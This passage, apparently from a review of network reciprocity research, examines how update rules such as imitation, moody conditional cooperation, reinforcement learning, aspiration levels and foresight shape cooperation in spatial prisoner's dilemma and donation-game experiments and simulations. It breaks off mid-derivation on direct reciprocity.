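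Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models using the design from the Spanish schools, and the models differed widely. A version of Llama 4 matched the pupils most closely, with the same early decline in cooperation and similar levels on both networks. On the grid with fixed neighbours, it cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for the pupils. But its individual players were much more alike than the pupils were, and they responded differently from the pupils to the number of neighbours who had cooperated.

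## Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

Many different rules can lead to 20 or 30% cooperation, so it is hard to infer how people decide from cooperation levels alone. But the experimenters also recorded every choice and what each player had seen before making it. To infer a decision rule, researchers treat each choice as one observation and estimate how the chance of cooperating depends on the player's own last action, the neighbours' last actions and the neighbours' payoffs. If people copy successful neighbours, payoffs should still matter after controlling for the player's and neighbours' actions.

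Grujić and Lenaerts fitted such a regression to the choices of 144 people in Brussels, who played 50 rounds on four-by-four grids. Players who had just cooperated were 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who had just defected. Each cooperating neighbour added less than 3 points, so four together added only 11.

The difficulty is that neighbours' payoffs and neighbours' actions move together. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, paid 30 cents to each of two cooperators and 10 cents to each of two defectors, while a defector who met a cooperator got 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. Everyone had four neighbours. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours therefore earned 30m cents, and a defector next to it with n cooperating neighbours earned 40 + 30n. The defector's lead was

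40 + 30(n − m).

A neighbouring defector's payoff lead over a cooperator shrinks as more of the cooperator's neighbours cooperate. A player who ignores payoffs but is more willing to keep cooperating when more neighbours cooperate will therefore defect more often when the lead is large, just as an imitator would.

### Switching to something no neighbour does

Traulsen and his co-authors analysed 5,760 choices by 240 students whose neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds. At the start, 62% of choices matched imitate-the-best. The share that did not match fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to about 16% by the end.

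The 62% overstates how much people imitated. With only two actions, a random choice matches the top earner's half the time. If 38% of choices did not match, about 76% of all choices would be random and only 24% imitation. By the last round, the random share would still be about 31%. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who imitated the best but chose at random this often, cooperation fell much as it had in the experiment, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference.

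Some players had four neighbours who had all done the same as they had. Under an imitative rule such a player can't switch, because no neighbour did anything different to copy. But 28% of the cooperators and 25% of the defectors in this position did switch. The figure for cooperators is based on only 45 cases, and the figure for defectors on 1,400.

Traulsen and his co-authors compare these switches to mutations, but they need not be random. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earned 1.20 euros and could earn 1.60 by defecting. A defector surrounded by defectors may have switched to try to get cooperation started.

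When some neighbours had chosen the other action, people were more likely to switch to it the more the best-paid of those neighbours had earned. The fitted probability that a cooperator switched was 66% if that neighbour had earned the same as the cooperator and 77% if the neighbour had earned a euro more. For a defector, it was 48% if the neighbour had earned the same and 36% if the neighbour had earned a euro less. This looks like very noisy pairwise comparison, and Traulsen and his co-authors interpreted it as imitation.

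### Shuffling the players

Under most conditions in these experiments, the highest earner in a neighbourhood is a defector, so anyone who defects appears to be copying the highest earner, whether or not they are. For example, if defectors earn most in 95% of neighbourhoods and people defect 75% of the time regardless of earnings, their choices will match the top earner's 72.5% of the time. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reanalyses Traulsen's data and reports that the share of choices matching the imitate-the-best rule was almost identical to the share of defections throughout the game.

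A player's choice can match imitate-the-best, the rule of copying the neighbour who earned the most, by chance. To measure how often this happens, researchers keep each player's sequence of choices but move the players to random positions on the grid. Players can't have influenced their new neighbours, so any remaining matches are coincidences. In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of choices matched the rule, but Grujić and colleagues found that this was not significantly more than after shuffling. In questionnaires afterwards, none of the 169 players said they had imitated the best neighbour.

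In Traulsen's data, the match was slightly but significantly higher than after shuffling. That sample was larger, and the payoffs and number of neighbours differed.

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues from both teams re-analysed Traulsen's experiment, the one in Madrid and the school grid in Aragón. They found that between 63% and 76% of choices matched imitate-the-best, and that shuffling the players gave similar figures. They concede that this does not strictly exclude imitate-the-best, but keeping the rule means treating between 24% and 37% of choices as mistakes. Rare mistakes can help cooperators spread, as simulations of mixed rules showed, but mistakes this common break up their clusters. In simulations with as much random switching as in Traulsen's data, fixed neighbours made no difference even on much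 larger grids.

The re-analysis also tested whether people respond to the size of the payoff difference. It sorted Traulsen's data by the number of cooperating neighbours, from none to four. Players in the same group have the same number of cooperating neighbours, but those neighbours' payoffs still vary because they depend on players further away. If people compare payoffs, those who see a larger difference should switch more often within each group.

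They did not. Nearly all the results fell within the range obtained by shuffling the players. Grujić and colleagues then simulated players who ignored payoffs and responded only to their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours. These players produced a curve much like the one Traulsen had fitted. Simulated players who followed the fitted payoff rule did not respond to cooperating neighbours the way people had.

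This is the best evidence against payoff comparison in these experiments. It is weaker for players with many cooperating neighbours, because such players were rare. It also provides little information about the step that network reciprocity needs most, in which a defector copies a cooperator who earns more, because defectors in Traulsen's experiment typically saw only cooperators who earned less than they did.

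### Moody conditional cooperation

The rule that fitted all three experiments best is called moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's own last action. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who defected mostly defect again, and having more cooperating neighbours either has no effect on them or makes them slightly less likely to cooperate.

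For the Madrid grid, with eight neighbours, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues use a cooperation probability of 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating after cooperating | 38% | 54% | 69% | 85% | 100% |
| Chance of cooperating after defecting | 15% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

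Part of the gap between the rows could arise without any moods. Suppose half the people cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, regardless of what happened before. Most people who cooperated in the last round then belong to the more cooperative half, so the chance that someone cooperates is 68% if they cooperated in the last round and 32% if they defected.

In the shuffling test, the rise along the first row disappeared but the gap between the rows remained. So people do respond to their neighbours' cooperation, while the gap partly reflects differences between people. In Madrid the pattern also held among the players who neither cooperated nor defected more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did. The number of these players fell from 125 in the first part to 91 in the last, while the number who always defected rose from 15 to 33.

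Some experiments have produced a different pattern. Grujić, Eke, Cabrales and two co-authors studied groups of two to five people and confirmed that choices depend on the player's last action, but found no significant effect of earlier rounds. Pairs behaved differently from larger groups, and their cooperation rose above 80% after an initial decline. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) had groups of four play a donation game with b/c = 2 for 20 rounds. With fixed partners, cooperation rose with the others' cooperation even among players who had just defected. A player's last action shifted the overall level of cooperation but did not change the response to others.

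### Why the network stops mattering

Gracia-Lázaro and his colleagues simulated 10,000 players who followed the rule in the table, alongside some who mostly cooperated and some who mostly defected. The level of cooperation was the same on every network and in a well-mixed population.

A short calculation gives that level for a population in which everyone is moody. If a share c of players cooperate and everyone sees an average neighbourhood, the share in the next round is

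c(0.38 + 0.62c) + (1 − c)(0.15 − 0.1c).

The fraction of people who cooperate, c, stays the same at 1 and at 0.21. Full cooperation is unstable because a few defections are enough to start a decline, so the population settles at 21%, close to the level in Madrid.

Clusters could change this result if they gave cooperators many more cooperating neighbours than average, but they hardly form under this rule. One more cooperating neighbour raises a cooperator's chance of cooperating by 7.75 percentage points and lowers a defector's by 1.25. When 21% of players cooperate, the average effect is an increase of only about 0.6 points. Any extra payoff a cluster earns also cannot help it spread, because the rule does not depend on payoffs.

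The model's numbers come from a single game, so its simulated players would behave the same way if b were raised, whereas real players may well react. In the ring experiments by Rand and his colleagues, for example, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected much less often when b/c was above k. The model explains why the network had no lasting effect in Madrid, but it can't predict what happens at higher benefit-to-cost ratios.

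### Learners who never look at their neighbours

Moody conditional cooperation describes behaviour without explaining where it comes from. One explanation is reinforcement learning based on an aspiration level.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated learners who knew only their own action and their average payoff per neighbour. Mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection 1, and a defector got 5 from a cooperator, who got 0. Take a player with four neighbours and an aspiration level of 0.5, who currently intends to cooperate with probability 50%. With the sensitivity to payoffs that gave a clear moody pattern in the simulations, one round changes that intention as follows:

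| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff per neighbour after cooperating | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| New intention to cooperate | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| Payoff per neighbour after defecting | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| New intention to cooperate | 40% | 12% | 3% |

A cooperator whose neighbours cooperate is satisfied and cooperates again, while a defector is always satisfied and defects again. These learners look like moody conditional cooperators to an observer, although they never see what anyone else does. After defecting, the simulated players' chance of cooperating stayed flat or fell only slightly as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. This is probably because most of them already had a low intention to cooperate, and because the model made every player do the opposite of what it intended 20% of the time.

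Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, had already reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their players all followed the moody rule from the start, each with its own parameters, and they tested which update rule would lead to the parameters seen in experiments. When players copied each other's parameters, usually only one set survived, and it differed from run to run. Best response led to full defection. Reinforcement learning led to stable parameters close to the experimental ones and to about 30% cooperation on every network. When 20% of the population always defected, cooperation fell to 25%, but the other players learned the same parameters.

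Ezaki and colleagues object that Cimini and Sánchez's model has the moody rule built in. The two models also require different aspiration levels, meaning the payoff people expect. Cimini and Sánchez's model needs a level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, while Ezaki and colleagues' model needs a lower one, between the payoff of an exploited cooperator and that of mutual defection. With a level that low, cooperation in Cimini and Sánchez's model can survive only where neighbours are fixed, so the network effect returns. Cimini and Sánchez consider such a low expectation implausible.

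When Horita and his co-authors fitted a learning model to real choices, they estimated an even lower aspiration level, below the smallest possible payoff. At that level, every outcome reinforces the last action, and a higher payoff reinforces it more. All three studies favour reinforcement learning, but their models of how people learn differ. Ezaki and Masuda (2017) report in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* that reinforcement learning approximately reproduces both the presence and the absence of a network effect in experiments, depending on b/c and the number of neighbours.

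Horita and colleagues also compared how well different rules fitted their data. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learning models fitted slightly better than the moody rule. In a public goods game with fixed partners, the moody rule fitted best. Small differences like these are to be expected. In a donation game, a player's last action, k and the number of cooperating neighbours together determine the player's payoff, so a regression on one round of history cannot distinguish repaying neighbours' cooperation from repeating what paid well.

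Changing the neighbours every round offers a way to separate the two. There is little point in repaying people one will not meet again, but one can learn from one's own payoffs either way. The results conflict:

| Experiment | Response to others' cooperation when neighbours changed |
|---|---|
| Madrid | Very different from the one with fixed neighbours |
| Horita and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Absent |
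| Traulsen and colleagues | Same moody pattern as with fixed neighbours |

The results from Madrid and from Horita's group suggest reciprocity, while Traulsen's suggest learning. Traulsen's control is weaker than it seems, because players in a group of 16 had a 4 in 15 chance of meeting any given person again in the next round.

### Evidence that people do imitate

Grujić and Lenaerts ran a more direct test by hiding neighbours' payoffs from some players. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and payoffs, while four saw only the actions. Players in those four groups couldn't work out the payoffs, because these depended on people they did not see. Each player had four neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 5.

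Their regression gives these probabilities of switching to the other action:

| Neighbour's lead over the player, in points | −10 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs hidden | 24% | 29% | 35% |
| Payoffs shown | 18% | 29% | 44% |

People responded more strongly to payoff differences when they could see them, and the effect grew with the difference. About two fifths of the response remained when payoffs were hidden, so that part can't come from comparing payoffs. It would be expected if players respond to their neighbours' actions or to their own earnings.

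Grujić and Lenaerts interpret the rest as imitation of more successful neighbours, but add that a large gap in earnings may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. Their regression treats 7,200 choices as separate observations, although only 144 people in nine groups made them, so it exaggerates how certain the result is. Still, this experiment changed only what people knew about payoffs, which the re-analyses of older data could not do.

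This imitation did not help cooperators. Cooperation began at about 50% and fell to about 30% in both versions, and was slightly lower when payoffs were visible, according to the regression over all choices. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators even though b/c was above k, so people who copied success mostly copied defection. This agrees with the result for pairwise comparison, where neighbours compete directly and cooperators lose.

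The evidence from outside networks is mixed too. Grujić and Lenaerts review experiments with Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price for everyone. Some found imitation of successful firms and others did not. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) helped explain why by varying whose results people could see. Players imitated when they saw their direct competitors' results, and more so when the difference in profit was larger. They were less inclined to copy people in the same role in other groups, although those people's circumstances were closer to their own. On a network, players see the payoffs of the neighbours they play with, which is the situation in which these subjects imitated.

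People may also differ in how they learn. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which some people learned from success and others from what most people did. These differences were partly linked to personality and cognitive ability. In another experiment they cite, people preferred whichever learning rule had predicted rewards more reliably in the past. A regression that pools everyone's choices would not clearly show either kind of learner. For example, the small excess of imitation over chance in Traulsen's data could come from everyone copying success occasionally or from a few people doing it most of the time.

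## What must an update rule do to keep unconditional cooperation alive?

A player with k neighbours always gains kc by defecting in the donation game. Any rule that reliably moves players to the action with the higher payoff next round therefore ends unconditional cooperation, whatever the network. Random mistakes keep some cooperators in the population, but under the logit rule they never make up more than half of it. To sustain more cooperation, players must do something other than pursue their own next payoff. They might treat their neighbours' payoffs as evidence of which action works better, care about their neighbours' payoffs as well as their own, stop looking for a better action once they earn enough, or consider later rounds.

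### Neighbours' payoffs as evidence

An imitator gives up kc because it treats a neighbour's payoff as a sign of what it would earn itself. This error can help cooperators only if some of them earn more than some defectors. Otherwise a result that Foster and colleagues proved for well-mixed populations applies. If players also occasionally change action at random, without bias, cooperators' average share is at most one half. The proof sets everyone's payoff equal to that of the poorest defector. This raises every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so it can only help cooperation. With equal payoffs the two actions are interchangeable, so each has an average share of one half.

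Clusters on a network overcome this limit because their cooperators, such as those in the two-by-two block, can earn more than the defectors at the edge.

It also matters whether players copy the top earner or compare the average payoff of each action. On a ring with b = 5 and c = 1, where a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, the last cooperator earns 3, the first defector earns 5 and the defector behind it earns 0. If the first defector copies the top earner among itself and its two neighbours, it keeps defecting. If it compares averages, cooperation scores 3 and defection 2.5, so it switches. When players compare averages, the row of cooperators grows whenever b/c is above 4. When they copy the top earner, the row never grows, however large b is. It stays the same length if b/c is above 2 and shrinks if b/c is below 2.

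*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with one-dimensional local interaction and imitation* (2016) reports a similar contrast for players on a circle who sometimes experiment. As experiments become rare, copying successful players leads to full defection, but copying successful actions can lead to full cooperation.

Wang, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, tested the comparison of averages on a grid with four neighbours per player. The smallest cluster that survived the harshest conditions was a cooperator surrounded by four other cooperators. With b = 5 and c = 1, the centre earns 16 and each outer cooperator earns 1, an average of 8.5. An outer cooperator's three defecting neighbours earn 10, 10 and 5, an average of 8.3, so it keeps cooperating. The cluster lasts as long as b/c is above 4.8. Under pairwise comparison, the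 outer cooperators would soon copy one of those defectors. In the simulations, cooperators needed clusters of about 76 players to survive under pairwise comparison but only about 7 when players compared averages.

When the benefit was high, however, comparing averages often left some defectors in place in cases where pairwise comparison removed them all.

One result seems to contradict the finding that cooperators do worse when players count their own payoff. Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, added a link from each player to itself under death-birth updating. On large networks where everyone has k neighbours, and where the link to oneself has the same weight as any other, their formula reduces to

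b/c > (k + 2)/2.

For k = 4 the threshold is 3, compared with 4 under ordinary death-birth updating and 6 under imitation updating, in which players also compete for their own place. The threshold is lower because Zeng's players also play the game with themselves, so a cooperator receives an extra b − c. The reduction thus comes from changing the game more than from changing how players learn. The earlier calculation of contests gives the same threshold. The cooperator's lead is now 2b − (k + 1)c two steps away and b − (k + 1)c one step away, and with k/2 contests at two steps for each one at one step, the total is positive if b/c > (k + 2)/2. Self-play also cuts the gain from defecting from kc to (k + 1)c − b, which is zero when b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4.

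### Neighbours' payoffs as aims

Players who want their neighbours to do well can also use their neighbours' payoffs without copying anybody. In *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010), two neighbours consider a random pair of actions and are more likely to adopt it the more it raises their joint income, assuming everyone else's actions stay the same.

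In a donation game, a player who switches to cooperation pays kc and its partner gains b. The pair's income changes by

b − kc.

If both neighbours switch to cooperation, their combined payoff changes by 2(b − kc), so the pair gains exactly when b/c > k. Death-birth updating has the same condition, but for a different reason: clustering gives a cooperator one more act of help than its rival receives. Here, the pair's payoff includes the benefit each member gives the other but not the benefit each gives its other k − 1 neighbours.

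The change in joint income does not depend on what other players do, so in the long run each player cooperates independently of the rest, with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(kc − b))). For k = 4, c = 1 and β = 1, this gives:

| b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Only the number of neighbours matters, not who is linked to whom. Cooperators do not cluster, and hubs cooperate least because cooperating with more neighbours lowers their payoff more.

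Szabó and colleagues ran their simulations on a grid, mostly with games other than the donation game. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with moderate noise, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and a defector earns T from a cooperator, cooperators died out under pairwise comparison once T exceeded 1.07. Under the joint rule they survived at every T, and above 1.41 they began to alternate with defectors in a chessboard pattern. Alternating gives a pair the highest total payoff when T + S is above 2, where S is a cooperator's payoff from a defector. In a donation game on the same scale, T + S always equals 1, so players have no reason to alternate.

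In a later model, Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, each player gives weight Q to its neighbours' income from their games with it and weight 1 − Q to its own. A player who cooperates changes this weighted sum by

k × [Qb − (1 − Q)c],

so it prefers to cooperate if b/c > (1 − Q)/Q:

| Weight on neighbours' income (Q) | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
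|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation preferred if b/c is above | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The number of neighbours no longer affects the threshold, because the player now counts the benefit to all of them, but it still affects how strongly the player prefers the better action. Q/(1 − Q) plays the same role here as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule, and Szabó and Szolnoki point out that biologists had used the same mathematics for relatives. In every game they studied, the population reaches the arrangement with the highest total payoff when Q is 1/2 and players make few mistakes. Caring only about others (Q = 1) works in the donation game, but in some other games it leaves everyone as badly off as selfish players would be, which Szabó and Szolnoki call the "lovers' dilemma".

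These rules keep cooperation alive with or without a sparse network, but they don't explain where the concern for others comes from. A selfish player always earns kc more than a cooperator with the same neighbours. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) mixes selfish and other-regarding players in one population, and reports more cooperation when the other-regarding players give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs.

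### Settling for enough

Aspiration-based players settle for an action that pays enough, even if another would pay more. In the model by Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, a player with aspiration level α switches action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(α − payoff))).

A player who earns exactly α switches half the time.

Du and his co-authors studied well-mixed populations. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, extended the analysis to any network, including networks in which some links carry more interactions than others. Players use their average payoff per game, and selection is weak. An action is then the more common one if its payoffs against the two possible actions have the larger sum. For cooperation in the donation game this requires

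(b − c) + (−c) > b + 0,

or −2c > 0, which is never true.

When payoffs have almost no influence, everyone switches at random. Each player then has on average as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones, so cooperators earn b/2 − c per game and defectors earn b/2. Cooperators are therefore less satisfied and switch more often. Players who switch this way never form the clusters that the rule b/c > k depends on.

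The result also holds when players have different aspiration levels or respond to dissatisfaction in different ways. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with imitation, where even a small difference in how individuals respond to payoffs can change which strategy is more common. Simulations with 1,000 players and nine combinations of network type and link weights matched the predictions for the aspiration rule.

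Cooperation still survives, however. Under weak selection, the share of cooperators is about 1/2 − βc/8, or 48.75% for β = 0.1 and c = 1. Under stronger selection, for example in a large well-mixed population with b = 5, c = 1, β = 1 and an aspiration level of 2, the share settles at about 40%. Cooperators then earn about 1 per game and switch 73% of the time, while defectors earn about 2 and switch 49% of the time. Because there are fewer cooperators, about as many players switch in each direction.

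Raising the benefit b to 50 while keeping the aspiration level at 2 lowers the share of cooperators to about 27%. Nearly everyone is satisfied and switches very rarely, but cooperators still switch more often than defectors. A higher benefit therefore reduces cooperation here, although it helps under death-birth updating. *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018) reports that formulas of this kind remain accurate beyond weak selection in public goods games, but are less accurate on networks when selection is very strong.

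In two-player games in a well-mixed population under weak selection, aspiration and imitation favour the same action. Du et al. show that they can favour different actions in larger groups. Suppose three people each choose whether to pay 1, and everyone receives 2.5 if at least two pay. Paying gains a person 1.5 if exactly one of the others pays and loses them 1 otherwise. Under imitation, the cases of none, one or two others paying have equal weight, so the sum is −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and imitation favours not paying. Under aspiration, the middle case occurs twice as often as either of the others, so the sum is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 and paying becomes the more common choice.

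Zhou and his co-authors show that, under weak selection, cooperation is more common than defection in the donation game when defectors' aspiration level exceeds cooperators' by more than c. If payoffs are summed and every node has the same degree k, the gap must exceed kc. Neither condition depends on b or on how the links are arranged. The gap has the same effect as adding more than c to the payoff for cooperating. The model assumes the gap, so the explanation depends on having a good reason to expect defectors to want more.

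Other versions change what dissatisfied players do. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, propose that satisfied players defect and dissatisfied ones cooperate, whatever they did before. If the chance of being dissatisfied follows the formula above, more than half the players in a large well-mixed population cooperate when the aspiration level is above (b − c)/2, half the payoff for mutual cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1, β = 1 and an aspiration level of 3, about 62% cooperate. Players help when they are doing badly and stop once others' help has made them content, which limits how far cooperation can spread.

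In Kroumi (2020), *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, dissatisfied players copy a neighbour, choosing successful ones more often, and satisfied players tend to stay as they are. If everyone has the same aspiration level and the same number of neighbours, his condition for the donation game reduces to

b/c > 3k/2,

or 6 for k = 4. The update rule combines two contests. The decision whether to stay effectively compares adjacent players, where a cooperator trails by kc. The choice of whom to copy compares players two steps apart, where it leads by b − kc, and this contest counts twice as much. The total, 2(b − kc) − kc, is positive if b/c > 3k/2.

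The network matters again because players copy each other. If defectors also aspire to higher payoffs than cooperators do, the condition (with payoffs averaged per game) becomes 2b/k + gap > 3c, where the gap is the difference between their aspirations. For b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, a gap above 0.5 is enough. In a large well-mixed population, the gap must be above 3, but if players never copy, a gap above 1 is enough.

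### Looking ahead

A player who knows that its neighbours imitate success can gain by cooperating, because its own action affects what they do next. A first hint of this was that the copier at the edge of the growing block eventually overtook a permanent defector.

A hypothetical example illustrates the incentive. A hub is linked to ten players who have no other neighbours, with b = 5 and c = 1. Four of the ten cooperate at first. Each outer player copies the hub if the hub earned more than they did, while the hub is free to cooperate or defect.

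If the hub cooperates, it earns 4 × 5 − 10 = 10. The six defectors earn 5 each, so they copy the hub, which then earns 10 × 5 − 10 = 40 a round. If the hub defects, it earns 20. The four cooperators earn −1 each, so they copy the hub, which then earns nothing.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub cooperates | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hub defects | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once everyone cooperates, the hub could earn 50 instead of 40 by defecting, but for only one round. In both situations it does better to cooperate if it values a payoff in the next round at more than a fifth of the same payoff now. By cooperating, it still gives up kc, or 10, in every round, but it gets this back because others copy it.

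Players whom nobody copies have no such reason to cooperate. If one outer player defects while the rest cooperate, it earns 5 instead of 4. The hub still earns 35 and has no reason to copy it, so a far-sighted outer player will go on defecting. The hub also loses its reason to cooperate if its neighbours stop imitating and look ahead too. They see that nobody copies them, so they all defect, and the hub does best to defect as well. Far-sightedness therefore supports unconditional cooperation only in players who have imitating neighbours and a position where a cooperator can visibly do well. In a well-mixed population, a cooperator always earns less than every defector, so others would never copy it for its success.

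The hub also has to know how its neighbours update, roughly how many already cooperate and how long the game will last. If only three of the ten cooperated at the start, a cooperating hub would earn 5, the same as the defectors, and convert none of them.

### If the rules themselves can spread

The models so far give everyone the same update rule or assign rules in advance. In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010), Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues let rules compete: a player who copies a neighbour's action also adopts that neighbour's update rule. They simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with 5,000 players, who had six neighbours on average, on networks with and without large hubs. Each population started with two of three rules: the replicator rule, imitate-the-best and a "Moran-like" rule (death-birth updating with payoff as fitness).

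The replicator rule completely replaced the Moran-like rule on every network and for every T, as long as some players started with it. The Moran-like rule is death-birth updating, the rule behind b/c > k.

Losing this contest doesn't show that players did worse by following the Moran-like rule. A Moran-like player copies a neighbour's action and rule in every round, even if the neighbour earns less. A player with the replicator rule copies only neighbours who earn more, and only some of the time. If all payoffs were equal, Moran-like players would keep turning into replicator players and none would turn back. The contest favours rules that make players change less readily, even if those rules don't earn them more.

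Imitate-the-best replaced the Moran-like rule only where cooperation took hold. On random networks without large hubs, all the cooperation came from players using imitate-the-best. Imitate-the-best lost to the replicator rule, but on these networks the population ended up with more cooperators than when everyone used the replicator rule from the start. Cardillo and colleagues report that Moyano and Sánchez found the same benefit from competing rules on a square grid in 2009.

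All three rules are imitative and use neighbours' payoffs, so the contest cannot show whether imitation would beat a rule such as best response. Having players copy rules along with actions would not be a fair test, because a best responder never copies its neighbours and so could never lose its rule, however little it earned.

Whether cooperation can survive a minority of best responders depends on how the majority copies. Suppose there is one best responder in a large field of cooperators on a grid with four neighbours, again with b = 5 and c = 1. It defects and earns 20, and under imitate-the-best its four neighbours copy it because the other cooperators they see earn 16. The four then earn 15 each. Every cooperator around them can still see another cooperator who earns 16, so the patch stops growing at five defectors. The patch stops at this size if b/c is above 4. Under pairwise comparison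 it would tend to keep growing, because each of its outer defectors earns more than any cooperator it touches.

Other mixtures combine two ways of updating in the same player. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), players sometimes respond to social pressure by copying a neighbour regardless of payoffs, and otherwise choose strategically. This copying acts much like random noise at the borders between cooperators and defectors, and it can increase cooperation, as imperfect imitation did in simulations by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez.

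Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) combined imitation by pairwise comparison with random changes of action. Their 10,000 players played a donation game with benefit-to-cost ratios between 2 and 11, either on a grid with four neighbours each or on one of two other networks with an average of four or six. Under imitation alone, cooperators died out when the ratio was low. When players changed at random 20% of the time, cooperators survived at every ratio tested on all three networks, in larger numbers than random changes alone would produce. Differences between the networks also shrank.

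These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mittal and colleagues that frequent random changes stop pairwise comparison from favouring cooperation. But Feng's players also have reputations, which rise when they cooperate and fall when they defect, and the model multiplies payoffs by reputation before players compare them. A habitual defector's reputation falls to zero, so its weighted payoff does too, however much it earns. Cooperators therefore have an advantage that does not come from the network, and the study cannot show how random exploration would affect cooperation without it.

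The table compares the main rules in the donation game. The conditions for death-birth updating, dissatisfied copying and aspirations assume weak selection.

| Update rule | What a player needs to know | What happens to unconditional cooperation | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | b, c and k | Disappears | No |
| Death-birth | Neighbours' actions and payoffs | Selection favours it if b/c > k | Yes |
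| Comparing the average payoff of each action | Neighbours' actions and payoffs, own payoff | Survives on a four-neighbour grid if b/c > 4.8 | Yes |
| Two neighbours maximise their joint income | b, c and k | Majority cooperate if b/c > k | Only through the number of neighbours |
| Weight Q on neighbours' income | b and c | Majority cooperate if b/c > (1 − Q)/Q | Not for the threshold |
| Same aspiration level for both actions | Own payoff | Survives, but below one half | Not for which action is more common |
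| Higher aspiration level for defectors | Own payoff | Majority cooperate if the gap exceeds c (payoffs averaged) | Not for which action is more common |
| Dissatisfied players copy a neighbour | Own payoff, neighbours' actions and payoffs | Selection favours it if b/c > 3k/2 | Yes |
| Looking ahead among imitators | How neighbours update, what they do and earn | Worthwhile for players whom others copy | Yes |

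## Can networks support cooperation without copying if cooperation is conditional?

A far-sighted player has reason to cooperate if its neighbours copy success, because it benefits later when they follow its example. Direct reciprocity, helping those who help back, gives it a reason that does not depend on copying, because its neighbours stop helping if it defects. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi modelled this in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*. They rejected copying because neighbours' circumstances differ, and they based their players' two strategies on the moody conditional cooperation seen in experiments.

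The players are either reciprocal cooperators or defectors. A defector always plays and always defects. A reciprocal cooperator helps its neighbours, but if one exploits it, the cooperator stops playing with that neighbour for a while and then tries again. During the pause, neither player gains or loses anything on that link. The cooperator decides this separately for each neighbour, so it can avoid one exploiter without hurting the others.

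After each round, every player has a small probability δ of revising its strategy. A revising player predicts its total income over the next h rounds under each strategy and picks the better one. It knows b, c, δ and how both types behave, but does not see what its neighbours earn or how many neighbours they have. It assumes its neighbours will keep their present strategies for all h rounds.

The revision rate δ also determines how long an exploited cooperator stays away. In each round, the cooperator returns with the probability that the exploiter has revised at least once since exploiting it. With δ = 0.01, a cooperator that is still away has a 1% chance of returning in the next round and a 9.6% chance in the tenth. With δ = 0.05, the value used in the main simulations, the average absence is 4.56 rounds.

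### When cooperating pays over a long horizon

Take a player with k neighbours, of whom kC cooperate. Let P be the share of rounds in which a reciprocal cooperator plays with a neighbour who always defects. If the player looks very far ahead, only its average income per round matters:

- kC(b − c) − (k − kC)Pc if it cooperates, because it gains b − c from each cooperating neighbour and now and then loses c to each defector,
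- kC × P × b if it defects, because each cooperating neighbour then plays with it only in a share P of rounds.

Cooperating pays more if

b/c > 1 + (k/kC) × P/(1 − P).

In the long run, P has to satisfy

P = Pδ + (1 − P)[(1 − δ)P + δ].

The first term covers cooperators whom the defector exploited in the last round and who play again with probability δ. The second covers those who stayed away, whose chance of returning has gone up from P to (1 − δ)P + δ. The solution is

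P = [√(4δ − 3δ²) − δ] / [2(1 − δ)],

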